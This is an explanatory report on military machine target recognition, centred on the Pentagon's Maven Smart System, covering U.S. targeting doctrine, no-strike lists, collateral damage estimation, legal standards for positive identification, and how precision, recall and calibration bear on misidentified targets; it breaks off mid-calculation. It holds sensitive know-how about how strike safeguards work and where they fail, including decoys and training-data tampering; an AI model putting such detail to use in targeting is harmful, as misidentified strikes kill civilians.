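# Machine target recognition and the safeguards against striking the wrong target

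## How is a military strike checked before it is carried out?

Machine target recognition is software that detects, classifies or proposes military targets from sensor data or records. Engineers began building it in the 1970s, usually under the name automatic target recognition. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Automatic Target Recognition to Accelerate Deliberate Targeting* (Beckett, 2020) cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute count of 154 such systems that armed forces had fielded by 2017, 50 of them decision aids. Some of the software guides missiles, while decision aids give information or recommendations to a person who decides whether to strike.

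Armed forces wrote their procedures for approving strikes before target recognition systems could supply targets in bulk. Staff must positively identify the target, check it against a list of places they may not attack, and estimate the harm to civilians. Whether these checks still catch errors in machine-supplied targets depends a good deal on how the checks work when people supply the targets.

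The most detailed public account of the procedures comes from two documents by the U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officers of the U.S. armed services. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) covers the whole targeting process, and *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) covers protected places and civilian harm. Both became public through freedom-of-information releases, and practice may have changed since. A Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine chart (2025) still lists a publication on joint targeting, without an edition date, and marks access to current joint publications as restricted. Defense Daily, a trade newspaper, reports that commands now use a later, classified edition of the no-strike instruction.

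### The legal duties behind the checks

The checks carry out the law-of-war duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets these duties out most fully. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it recognises all three duties, and the Pentagon explains how it interprets them in its public *Law of War Manual*, revised in July 2023.

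Distinction means that attackers may direct operations only against combatants and military objectives (article 48). Civilians are immune from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities (article 51). An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage; if attackers are in doubt about a place that civilians normally use, such as a school, they must presume it is civilian (article 52).

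Proportionality applies when the target is lawful but civilians are close to it. Articles 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbid an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The treaty sets no ratio, so the commander has to judge whether the harm would be excessive.

Under the duty of precautions (article 57), planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must also call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. In their 2015 instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff judge what is "feasible" by what is practicable given the information reasonably available at the time.

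Much of the targeting process is meant to foresee the harm a strike could cause. Thorne (2020) argues in *Warriors and War Algorithms* that distinction and proportionality both depend on foreseeability, since attackers can avoid only the harm they can foresee.

### One target through the cycle

Suppose an intelligence analyst suspects that a warehouse on the edge of a town holds rockets. Under U.S. doctrine, the warehouse then enters the joint targeting cycle, which has six phases. The phases can overlap, and staff often return to an earlier one.

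The first phase began before anyone had noticed the warehouse, when the joint force commander, who leads all the U.S. forces in an operation, issued objectives and priorities. The commander also set criteria for identifying targets and decided who could validate and approve each target.

In the second phase, target development, analysts open an electronic folder on the warehouse and record where it is, what it does for the enemy and how it could be damaged. Once the folder meets a minimum standard, the warehouse goes on a list of candidate targets. If the commander sees a high risk that analysts have mistaken its function, or that civilians also use it, the intelligence agencies can vet it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made this vetting optional, reasoning that vetting every target would overload the agencies. The commander is not bound by any doubts the agencies express.

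Next, a board or similar body validates the target. With advice from military lawyers, it checks that the warehouse fits the commander's guidance and that an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a force may fire. A validated target goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if some limit applies, such as a ban on cluster munitions. The commander of the air, land or naval component can then nominate it for attack in a given period. Doctrine also uses "nomination" for the analyst's first proposal of the warehouse, and recognition software can put a target into the system at this earlier stage.

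In the third phase, specialists called weaponeers work out which weapons would have the desired effect, and trained staff estimate the damage to the surroundings. In the fourth phase, the joint force commander approves, rejects or amends the prioritised list, and staff issue orders to the units. Targets that are politically sensitive or likely to cause heavy civilian harm go to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

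The fifth phase is the attack. The unit plans its mission and, because the approval may be days old, confirms that the warehouse is still at the location listed in the folder, still a valid target and still worth striking. In the sixth phase, analysts assess the physical damage, the weapon's performance and any harm to civilians, and recommend whether to strike again.

Allied practice is similar, but some terms differ. U.S. doctrine defines a target by the function it performs for the adversary. NATO's 2021 doctrine defines a target as any area, structure, object, person or group against which a force can use lethal or non-lethal means to create an effect. The United States entered a formal reservation and kept the right to follow its own doctrine in coalition operations. It had also objected to the previous edition, NATO (2016), which recorded the U.S. position that joint targeting is only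 for a named adversary in an approved plan or order. NATO's broader definition does not by itself allow allies to bomb more, because it covers non-lethal measures.

### The three safeguards

Positive identification is the required level of certainty that an object or person is a lawful military target. U.S. rules of engagement usually set that level at "reasonable certainty", without a percentage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe identification as observing and analysing a target's characteristics through visual recognition, electronic emissions, systems that tell friend from foe, or other physical signatures. Each combatant command, the headquarters for a region or function, sets its own detailed requirements. Staff identify a target once while developing it and again just before the attack.

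The no-strike list is a record of places that forces may not attack. The most sensitive category includes hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps and dams; a second category covers homes, markets, power supplies and other civilian facilities. The regional command builds the list and its commander approves it. Staff first search a national intelligence database by category code (43410 for hospitals, for example), then add places that other agencies and allies report. Each entry's location must be as accurate as a target's. The Defense Intelligence Agency looks for errors such as wrong coordinates, duplicate records and incorrect codes. Staff must compare the target lists with the no-strike list whenever either changes, and check each target against the latest no-strike list before an attack.

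The law of war protects an object such as a school or hospital for as long as it keeps its civilian or medical function. A school in which fighters store weapons may become a lawful target, but the combatant commander or a designated officer must remove it from the list of protected objects before a strike can normally go ahead. The list is only an administrative record, so a hospital is protected even if nobody has entered it in the database.

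Collateral damage estimation is the procedure for predicting harm to civilians and civilian objects from a planned strike. An analyst works through up to five levels. At each of the first four, the analyst looks up the weapon's collateral effects radius in a table. This is the distance within which the risk of harm exceeds a set threshold. The analyst draws this radius around the target and searches the area inside it for civilian objects. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can stop. Otherwise the analyst moves to the next level, which narrows the choice of weapon or fuze, or changes how the weapon arrives, to shrink the area.

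For the first three levels, the threshold is a 10 percent chance of serious wounds to a person standing unprotected in the open. At the fourth, it is 1 percent structural damage to neighbouring buildings, which assumes that people indoors are harmed mainly by collapse and debris. If civilian objects are still inside the area, the fifth level requires a casualty estimate based on population-density tables and what is known about local habits. A target with both military and civilian uses always needs this estimate. Under the 2015 instruction, if the estimate exceeded a preset number, called the noncombatant casualty cutoff value, the decision went to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The Pentagon dropped that number from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily.

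The radius also includes a margin for inaccuracy. Analysts combine the distance from the aimpoint within which 90 percent of weapons land (CE90) with the distance from the recorded position within which the target really lies 90 percent of the time (TLE90):

TE90 = √(CE90² + TLE90²)

If the two errors are 6 and 8 metres, the total error is 10 metres. This margin allows for a warehouse that stands a few metres from its recorded coordinates, but it doesn't protect a clinic misidentified as a warehouse.

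The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge other gaps. The method assumes that the weapon works as designed. It leaves out secondary explosions, such as those from rockets inside the warehouse, and people whose presence nobody can predict, such as passers-by and drivers on a nearby road. Analysts should normally use images no more than 90 days old, though a commander may extend this limit to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change.

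The safeguards follow a fixed order, and each depends on the ones before it. A collateral damage estimate starts with five questions, the first of which is whether anyone has positively identified the target. If nobody has, the process stops. The analyst confirms that the identification exists but does not repeat it. The 2015 edition reworded the question to make clear that identification is not primarily the estimator's job. The analyst then outlines the target, confirms that the rules of engagement allow an attack, and looks for protected places nearby, first on the no-strike list and then in the imagery for any the list lacks. The remaining questions are whether a less destructive weapon could be used, how many casualties to expect, and whether the harm would be excessive or the decision belongs at a higher level.

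Misidentifying a target can therefore also distort the estimate of civilian harm. If analysts mistake a clinic for a rocket store with no civilian use, the estimator draws the radius around the clinic and counts the neighbours but not the patients. The no-strike list could still stop the attack if it includes the clinic at the correct location. The Joint Chiefs of Staff report in a footnote that, according to operational feedback, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. They give no figures, but the footnote suggests that a better blast model would not fix the main source of error.

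### What shrinks when time is short

The warehouse was a deliberate target because staff knew about it in advance and planned the attack. Dynamic strikes hit targets that appear or become available during current operations, usually within the same 24 hours. A typical target is a rocket launcher that drives out of a tunnel. For dynamic strikes, the fifth phase of the cycle expands into six quick steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Sensors detect the launcher, and operators fix its position, positively identify it and keep it in view. Operations staff then validate the target, check it against the no-strike list and other restrictions, estimate the civilian harm and obtain approval. A unit attacks, and someone makes a first assessment of the result. One aircraft with both sensors and weapons can perform most of this sequence, with what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call "a much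 abbreviated coordination and approval process".

All the safeguards and the same general standard of diligence still formally apply, but less work goes into each safeguard. The folder on the launcher holds less detail than the folder on the warehouse. Operations staff on duty can validate the launcher as a target during the "target" step, whereas a deliberate target would go before a board. Outside agencies seldom have time to vet it.

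Damage estimation changes most in a dynamic strike. A certified analyst in an operations centre normally produces the formal estimate, but in a dynamic strike a forward observer, an aircrew or a controller who directs aircraft from the ground may make a field estimate instead, typically as a spoken judgment over the radio. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe field estimation as a "degraded mode" that can increase risk. They want a certified analyst somewhere in the approval chain and typically do not authorise the fourth, more refined level of analysis.

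Forces must still check targets against the no-strike list, but they may attack a listed site that has lost its protection before removing it from the list if intelligence confirms its military use and the need is urgent, or if troops are taking fire from it. In those cases, avoiding a wrong strike depends almost entirely on how well the site is identified, and that identification is made under the most pressure.

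Commanders can also feel pressure to move planned targets onto the faster track. Beckett, a U.S. Air Force Reserve officer, interviewed five officers with direct knowledge of targeting in the campaign against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. One recalled that targets passed through at least seven entities during vetting, and another said that separate bodies repeated the intelligence review, the choice of weapon and the damage estimate. A strike cell in Baghdad responded with a procedure it called "Planned Dynamic", which bypassed joint doctrine and produced strikes in as little as three hours.

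Beckett treats the repeated reviews as a defect and suggests that recognition software could speed up vetting or even eliminate it. Five interviews are good evidence that officers found the process slow, but much weaker evidence that the repetition was useless. That depends on whether the later reviewers looked for new evidence or reread the first analyst's folder.

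## What does machine target recognition do, and how accurate is it?

Recognition software turns sensor data into a proposed target in about six steps: sensing, detection, classification, tracking, fusion and nomination. A mistake at one step carries over to the next unless later data contradict it. How much checking a nominated target still needs depends on which steps the software performs and how often it gets them wrong.

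### From sensor to nomination

Suppose again that a rocket launcher drives out of a tunnel. A sensor has to record it first, and every type of sensor has weaknesses. An ordinary camera needs light and clear air. An infrared camera records heat, so a launcher with a cold engine can be hard to distinguish from ground of the same temperature. Synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from radio echoes collected along the path of an aircraft or satellite, works at night and through cloud, but a vehicle's radar image changes greatly with the viewing angle. Project Maven, the Pentagon's main recognition programme, uses radar and infrared as well as ordinary images, according to an official interviewed in Bloomberg's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project* (2024).

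In the detection step, a neural network draws a box around each part of an image that probably contains an object of interest and gives the box a confidence score. Engineers train the network on images in which people have labelled such objects by hand; thousands of people did this labelling for Maven. In video, the network may find an object in one frame and miss it in the next. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on Maven in 2026, says this made the boxes flicker on and off when U.S. forces first tried the software in Somalia, and the drone analysts soon stopped using it.

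Classification assigns the object to a category, such as vehicle, then truck, then rocket launcher. Finer categories are harder to assign correctly. A basic classifier can choose only among the categories in its training data, so it may label a crane truck as a launcher because that is the closest match. Engineers can add an option to reject unfamiliar objects, but they need to test that too. Similarly, a model will not identify a red cross on a roof unless someone trained it to recognise protective emblems.

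Tracking links detections over time so that operators know they are still watching the same vehicle. If the launcher passes under a bridge and a similar truck comes out, the tracker may follow the truck. The original identification was correct, but it no longer applies to the object on the screen.

Fusion combines the track with other data, such as intercepted radio signals or a human source's report. U.S. Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in its version of Maven in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Agreement between sources makes an identification more reliable only if the sources are independent, so two feeds that repeat the same report count as one piece of evidence.

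In the last step, a person or a machine proposes the launcher for attack. U.S. forces often use a weaker term than "target" at this step. When they passed locations to Ukraine in 2022, they called them "points of interest", partly to avoid implying that the United States was choosing targets in the war. Central Command's spokesperson used the same term in 2026 for the output of the command's AI tools.

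OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 U.S. Army exercise in which a program scanned satellite images at a base in North Carolina and identified a decommissioned tank. The program prompted soldiers to confirm the find. They did, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The program had correctly recognised a tank, but in a war a decommissioned tank would hardly be worth a rocket. A commander can't learn from the recognition step whether a tank still works, who controls it or who is standing next to it.

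### Images, people and records

News reports use "AI targeting" for at least three kinds of software: programs that recognize objects in imagery, programs that score people using personal data, and programs that assemble targets from existing records. These kinds rely on different evidence, and we can infer very little about the accuracy of one from figures for another.

Object recognition is the easiest to check. An analyst who sees a box around a supposed tank can look at the image and disagree. Engineers can also measure its errors fairly well if they have images whose contents they know.

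Person-scoring software estimates from someone's data whether that person belongs to an armed group. The U.S. National Security Agency's SKYNET programme searched phone records for possible al-Qaeda couriers and treated habits such as swapping SIM cards in one handset as suspicious. Lavender, a database that Israeli forces used in Gaza, listed tens of thousands of Palestinian men that software had linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. An analyst can't settle whether someone is a member by looking at a picture. Accuracy is also much harder to measure, because engineers rarely have a reliable list of who belongs to the group. If they train and test the software on the same intelligence service's past judgments, they measure agreement with those judgments, including the mistaken ones.

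Record-based software searches data that an armed force already holds. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that commanders can have Maven list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the databases that hold many of the underlying U.S. records, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes that infrastructure as ageing. Software can retrieve a record correctly and still propose the wrong building if the record is out of date, and better recognition of objects such as tanks would not correct the record. According to a preliminary U.S. assessment that Klare cites, maps failed to show that a former military building in Minab, Iran, had become a school, which a U.S. missile then struck.

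Many systems combine these functions. Israel's Gospel searches surveillance data for buildings, equipment and people and recommends targets to an analyst. Maven combines image recognition with records and many other feeds, so anyone reviewing a target has reason to ask where the proposal came from.

### The Maven Smart System

The name "Maven" causes some confusion because it refers to two things. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 to find objects in drone video, produces recognition models. The Maven Smart System is a separate software platform, built by the data-analysis company Palantir, that displays the output of those models alongside other data and helps staff act on it. The platform can be useful even when the recognition models are weak, and this was apparently the case for several years.

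Users see a map, and in the demonstration Manson described to Bloomberg, yellow boxes marked points of interest and blue boxes marked things not to hit, such as schools, hospitals and friendly forces. A user could ask for all ships and then narrow the search to a type of warship. According to CSIS, the user can then select a detected target and compare the aircraft or other weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, and a recommendation algorithm can rank them. The user can order the strike and watch its effects in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to require eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

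Maven can save a lot of time. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) examines how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the platform through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. About 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. However, the study measures efficiency, and a cell can efficiently process targets that include mistakes.

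The platform spread quickly after the corps used it to support Ukraine in 2022. By early 2024, U.S. forces had used Maven to help choose targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria and to find rocket launchers in Yemen. The Pentagon signed a $480 million contract for the platform in May 2024 and raised its ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. NATO bought its own version in 2025. By March 2026, every U.S. combatant command was using the platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

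On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. A program of record has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year plan. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) reports that Feinberg's memo also moved the platform's administration from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, to the Pentagon's digital and AI office. Emelia Probasco told DefenseScoop that the platform had grown fast partly because it had very little formal structure, and that one result was that users lacked formal training.

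The order came ten days into the U.S. campaign against Iran. Klare reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. U.S. forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the campaign's first 24 hours and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in 38 days. CSIS calls the first-day total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven.

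That comparison probably overstates the software's contribution. The number of targets a force can hit in a day also depends on its aircraft, its missiles and how many target folders analysts completed before the war. Manson herself told Hendrix that the first-day total was not necessarily due to AI, although she confirmed in her reporting that Central Command used Maven. The pace of the campaign also does not suggest that finding targets was the main limit. According to GZERO Media (2026), the platform could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. The White House figures average roughly 340 targets a day.

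In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says the language models were speeding up the steps that lead to a decision, not finding targets in imagery as the recognition models do. The main language model was Anthropic's Claude, until the Pentagon barred the company in a dispute over permitted uses. According to a CSIS summary, a former Maven technology chief said language models can take in thousands of detections from the recognition models and identify patterns over time. If some of those detections are false, the language model works from the errors too, and an analyst who reads only its summary may never look at the images.

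Probasco classes Maven as a decision-support system. It does not decide whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive or whether to fire. U.S. officials maintain that commanders make the final decision. However, people do less of the work that leads up to it. Manson counted six points in the decision cycle where people took part, based on her reporting in 2023 and 2024. With Maven, computers replaced people at three of those points, and the person became a supervisor at a fourth. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that it would be "a big deal" if forces moved from using the platform to propose targets for human review to using it to run the targeting itself.

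### How to count the errors

In reports about recognition software, "accuracy" can mean several things, and the differences matter to anyone deciding how far to trust a detection. The table gives invented results for two settings of a model that examines 1,000 vehicles, 50 of which are rocket launchers.

| Threshold | Launchers flagged (true positives) | Launchers missed (false negatives) | Other vehicles flagged (false positives) | Other vehicles not flagged (true negatives) | Precision | Recall |
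|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 60 | 890 | 40% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 25 | 25 | 5 | 945 | 83% | 50% |

A false positive is a reported launcher that is really something else, and a false negative is a launcher that the model misses. Precision is the share of flagged vehicles that really are launchers:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

Recall is the share of real launchers that the model flags:

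recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

The threshold is the confidence score above which the software shows a detection to the user. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 removes most of the false alarms in the table, but the model then misses half of the launchers. The right setting depends on the purpose. A commander who fears a rocket attack may want high recall, while a lawyer reviewing strikes in a town will care more about precision.

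Overall accuracy, the share of all vehicles that the model sorts correctly, does not show the effect of this choice. At the lower threshold it is 93 percent, even though most of the alarms are false. A program that never flagged anything would score 95 percent, because 95 percent of the vehicles are not launchers. Precision also falls when real targets become rarer, so a figure measured on a test range full of tanks will not apply to a city.

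A model is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right, so that about 90 percent of the detections with a score of 0.9 are correct. Engineers can check calibration on test images and adjust the scores, but the adjustment holds only if new images resemble the test images. If a model is badly calibrated, raising the threshold may not help much, because many of its wrong detections have high scores too.

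### What happened when conditions changed

Reports on Maven's first months give accuracy figures that seem to conflict but could describe the same model. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites an accuracy of about 80 percent for people, vehicles and types of building, one week into combat trials with drone video in the Middle East. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, says that more than half of the detections in the early deployment in Somalia were wrong. Location may explain part of the gap, but a single model can also produce both kinds of result. In the first row of the table, the software finds 80 percent of the launchers, and 60 percent of its alarms are false. Neither account defines its measure closely enough to determine whether the figures conflict.

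Even a model with many false alarms could be useful. During one live raid in Somalia, the software detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed. For troops on the ground, a warning like that may be worth the distraction of many false alarms, but it would be a poor basis for an air strike.

Bloomberg published the best-known comparison of Maven with human analysts in February 2024. Analysts at the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84 percent of the time, and Maven about 60 percent. Experts told Bloomberg that Maven's figure could fall as low as 30 percent if the image contained snow or cloud, or if the software was searching for a new type of object. Much of the U.S. military's imagery came from the Middle East, and *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that the training data emphasised deserts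 and that success rates dropped elsewhere.

These figures have circulated widely, often without their limitations. Bloomberg did not report how many images the test used, how long the analysts had, or how often either side reported a tank where there was none. The 60 percent therefore looks more like recall than precision, and a commander could not use it to estimate what share of Maven's reported tanks were real. The analysts, at 84 percent, still misidentified about one tank in six. The figures also date from February 2024 at the latest, which is old for recognition models.

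In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental targeting program that performed well in ideal conditions, with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When the testers used a different sensor to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead, accuracy fell to "maybe about 25 percent", according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a report from the defence news site Defense One.

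The 90 percent figure was the program's confidence in its own outputs, though later retellings sometimes treat it as the result the Air Force expected. Simpson said that the program was "confidently wrong", which could mean that its average score was about 0.9 or that it gave high scores to about nine outputs in ten. Either way, the program was poorly calibrated as well as inaccurate, and its scores would not have warned an operator. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test cannot show which change lowered the accuracy. The 25 percent figure also comes from a single experimental program, so it shows how badly such a program can perform but is not an estimate for other systems.

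Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, calls this problem brittleness, meaning that an algorithm cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. Training data with too many images from one angle or sensor and too few from others will cause it. A driverless-car company can send cars out to photograph more pedestrians, but an air force can't easily photograph Chinese or Russian missile launchers from every side and in every season. Developers therefore fill gaps in the data with artificial images generated from real ones, though the model may then have learned features of the artificial images rather than features of the launcher.

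Retraining can recover at least some of the lost performance. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven's models were poor at finding tanks and not well adapted to snow. Manson recounts in Bateman and Manson that the 18th Airborne Corps gathered more satellite images and pressed its suppliers to retrain the models overnight, using the long column of Russian tanks on the road towards Kyiv. Bloomberg counted more than 50 rounds of improvement to the platform in ten months. By May the corps was frequently passing points of interest to the Ukrainians, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest, according to Kraus. These counts suggest that the staff found the output useful, but they don't show how many of the points were real Russian equipment, or how many the software found before a person did.

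Ukraine was in some ways a favourable case for retraining, because a long column of tanks on a road gives engineers plenty of clearly identifiable examples. A few launchers hidden among farm buildings would provide far fewer, and the enemy could change the launchers' appearance after the model had been trained.

### What is known about systems in use today

Much of the detailed public evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns drones at sea. Engineers took Maven models that had searched satellite images and adapted them to run on drones, using a large new collection of images of Chinese vessels. In a demonstration in the summer of 2025, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff saw the software recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson says in Bateman and Manson that the software recognised the ship only some of the time, and that target recognition on these drones has not succeeded so far. She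 told Hendrix that on small drone boats, spray on the lens could interrupt the tracking of a ship. There were also problems beyond recognition itself. Models arrived late, they were hard to install on many different drones, and some drone makers preferred their own software.

Officials told Manson that they would accept more errors at sea than on land, because a missile that misses a ship usually hits water. This reasoning applies better to missed shots than to misidentified ships. If the software labels a ferry as a destroyer, the missile may hit the ferry as aimed. The officials' argument also assumes that civilian vessels have had time to leave the area.

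Enemies will try to cause errors. Camouflage mainly causes false negatives because it hides real equipment, while decoys cause false positives. An inflatable launcher with the right shape and a heat source may fool both a camera and an infrared sensor, in which case combining them makes the system more confident in a wrong identification. A Ukrainian weapons maker quoted by Air Force Times in 2026 said that autonomous targeting is effective in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged". His qualification deserves some weight because he has little reason to exaggerate the limits of weapons he sells, but he gave no test results to support it. An enemy could also tamper with training data. Manson raised this risk in 2024, along with the risk that accuracy gradually falls as conditions diverge from those in the training data.

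There is less public evidence about Maven's current recognition models. CSIS writes that the platform's performance has "improved dramatically" since the 2023 and 2024 exercises, but the assessment it refers to measured how much work a small staff could do. It gives figures for users, data sources and speed, but no error rate. Kraus notes that Project Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years and that its budget is classified. When DefenseScoop asked about the 2026 handover between agencies, the Pentagon declined to comment, citing operations security.

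The models have probably improved since 2024, given the money spent and the general progress in computer vision. It is less clear how much they have improved in snow, in cities or against decoys, and an average score would not show this. A useful evaluation would report precision and recall for a specific type of object, sensor and terrain, and how reliable the confidence scores remained when any of those changed.

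In the meantime, the people who use the software have to notice when it performs worse. Soldiers told Probasco that they had seen the algorithms get worse as the weather changed, and that they worked with the developers to improve them. The 18th Airborne Corps was unusually well placed to do this because it had engineers close at hand and a new round of development and testing every 90 days. In an exercise, staff can also check detections against the known positions of practice targets. A unit at war seldom has known positions to check against, and may learn that a detection was false only after the strike.

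## Can a machine's output count as positive identification?

U.S. doctrine already lets machine output contribute to positive identification. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2015 definition of the term lists "non-cooperative target recognition" among the methods, which means recognising an aircraft or vehicle from its radar echo or another signature, without any signal from its crew. The definition does not exclude a Maven detection. It is harder to say how much a detection can prove, because positive identification is a conclusion about what a force may lawfully attack, while recognition software mostly registers what something looks like.

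### What the standard demands

An earlier definition is more demanding. The 2009 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's no-strike instruction, as quoted by Thorne, required staff to define the object by its function and location, and to be reasonably certain that the law of war and the rules of engagement allowed them to attack it. Thorne shortens the definition to who, what and where, which leaves out the legal conclusion.

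U.S. forces adopted the positive identification standard for ground combat at the start of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, according to *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019) by Schmitt, a law professor, and Schauss, a U.S. Army lawyer. They think the word "positive" misleads soldiers because it suggests a fixed level of proof, which the law does not set. As a matter of policy, commanders can also set a stricter requirement than the law does, so an attack that fails to meet the standard may still be legal.

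Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The delegates who drafted the protocol in the 1970s never settled how much doubt that takes. They rejected a proposal from Belgium and Britain to presume that a person was a civilian until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that the person was about to commit a hostile act. Read literally, the rule would bar an attack whenever any doubt remained, but Schmitt and Schauss argue that states have never fought that way.

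There is broad agreement that speculation is not enough, but the wording of the standard varies, and none of the three phrases quoted here is defined as a percentage. The British manual gives people the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial". U.S. rules cards in Iraq required "reasonable certainty", and a 2013 White House policy required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields.

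Schmitt and Schauss discuss two scholars who would vary the required certainty with the target. Geoffrey Corn borrows his standards from U.S. search-and-seizure law. He would accept reasonable suspicion for obvious enemy equipment, probable cause for objects that civilians normally use, and a preponderance of evidence (more likely than not) for civilians who seem to be taking part in the fighting. Adil Haque sets a higher minimum. The evidence that a person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence against, and there must be enough reliable evidence to justify forming a belief at all. Above that minimum, he would require more certainty about a group's minor clerk than about its leader, because mistakenly sparing the clerk would do the attacker little harm.

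Schmitt similarly considers the target's value, though he rejects fixed thresholds. In *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a post on the West Point law-of-war blog Articles of War, he argues that attackers may accept more uncertainty if the target is more valuable, and less if a mistake would harm more civilians. The Pentagon's revised *Law of War Manual* is close to this view. Under the manual, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, but they may attack despite some doubt if they act in good faith and take feasible steps to verify the target.

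Brian Cox, a retired U.S. Army lawyer, objected to this in another post in Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision* series. The Pentagon did not specify how much information overcomes the presumption, so he doubts that a lawyer could give a commander useful advice about it. His complaint seems fair. He would rely instead on the war-crimes rule that an attacker is guilty only if they knew the target was civilian. That rule helps a court decide whether to convict someone after a strike, but it offers little help to a commander who does not yet know what the target is.

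It makes sense to leave the standard of reasonable certainty flexible, since the consequences of a mistake vary. But recognition software needs a threshold, and someone has to choose it. If staff treat every detection that scores above 0.8 as identified, they have in effect set reasonable certainty at 0.8. If the score is poorly calibrated, 0.8 will not correspond to an 80% chance that the identification is correct.

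### Form, identity and status

An identification can include claims about an object's form ("that is a truck"), its identity ("that is this man's truck") and its status ("that truck is a lawful target"). It can be right about the form and identity and still be wrong about the status.

Image recognition identifies an object's form, and changes in weather, terrain and viewing angle cause errors. Software can also help establish identity by matching a face, following a vehicle or locating a phone, although someone other than the owner may be carrying the phone. People also make mistakes about identity without software. In 1999, U.S. aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for a different building.

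Status usually depends on facts that an image doesn't show. A Pentagon manual quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* gives the example of a front company that ships weapons for a terrorist network. The company is a target because of what it ships, but its office may look like any other. Schmitt and Schauss describe an armed man walking towards an insurgent camp, who may belong to the group or may carry a gun because the area is lawless. Thorne points out that the law of war allows hospitals to have armed guards and to hold weapons taken from wounded patients. A model trained to find armed men could correctly detect the guns, and an analyst could then wrongly conclude that the hospital was a military post.

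A target's appearance is sometimes nearly enough to establish its legal status. In a war between states, a tank or a warship is almost always a military objective. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf 2025) uses the uniform as an example of a "proxy feature", one that does not itself make a person a lawful target but usually accompanies the fact that does. If both armies wear uniforms and no one else does, the chance that a uniformed person is a civilian is too small to matter in practice. But a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight is still protected, even in uniform.

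Many armed groups avoid uniforms, so software has to combine weaker features. Wolf imagines ten, such as frequent changes of phone. A person with all ten might have a 90 percent chance of belonging to the group, and a person with nine perhaps 75 or 80 percent. A model can therefore estimate whether someone belongs to a class of people, but whether a force may attack that class is a separate legal question, which people normally settle beforehand. Wolf found no sign that armed forces leave that question to software.

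Software that picks names from a database also adds a step to identification. A soldier at a checkpoint can decide that the man in front of him is an enemy fighter without knowing his name. After the software picks a name, someone must still find that person and confirm that it is him, and each step can go wrong.

### How likely is a flagged object to be a real target?

Suppose that a model examines 10,000 vehicles and 2 percent of them, or 200, are real targets. It detects 90 percent of the real targets and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other vehicles. It therefore flags 180 real targets and 490 of the 9,800 others:

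180 / (180 + 490) ≈ 27%

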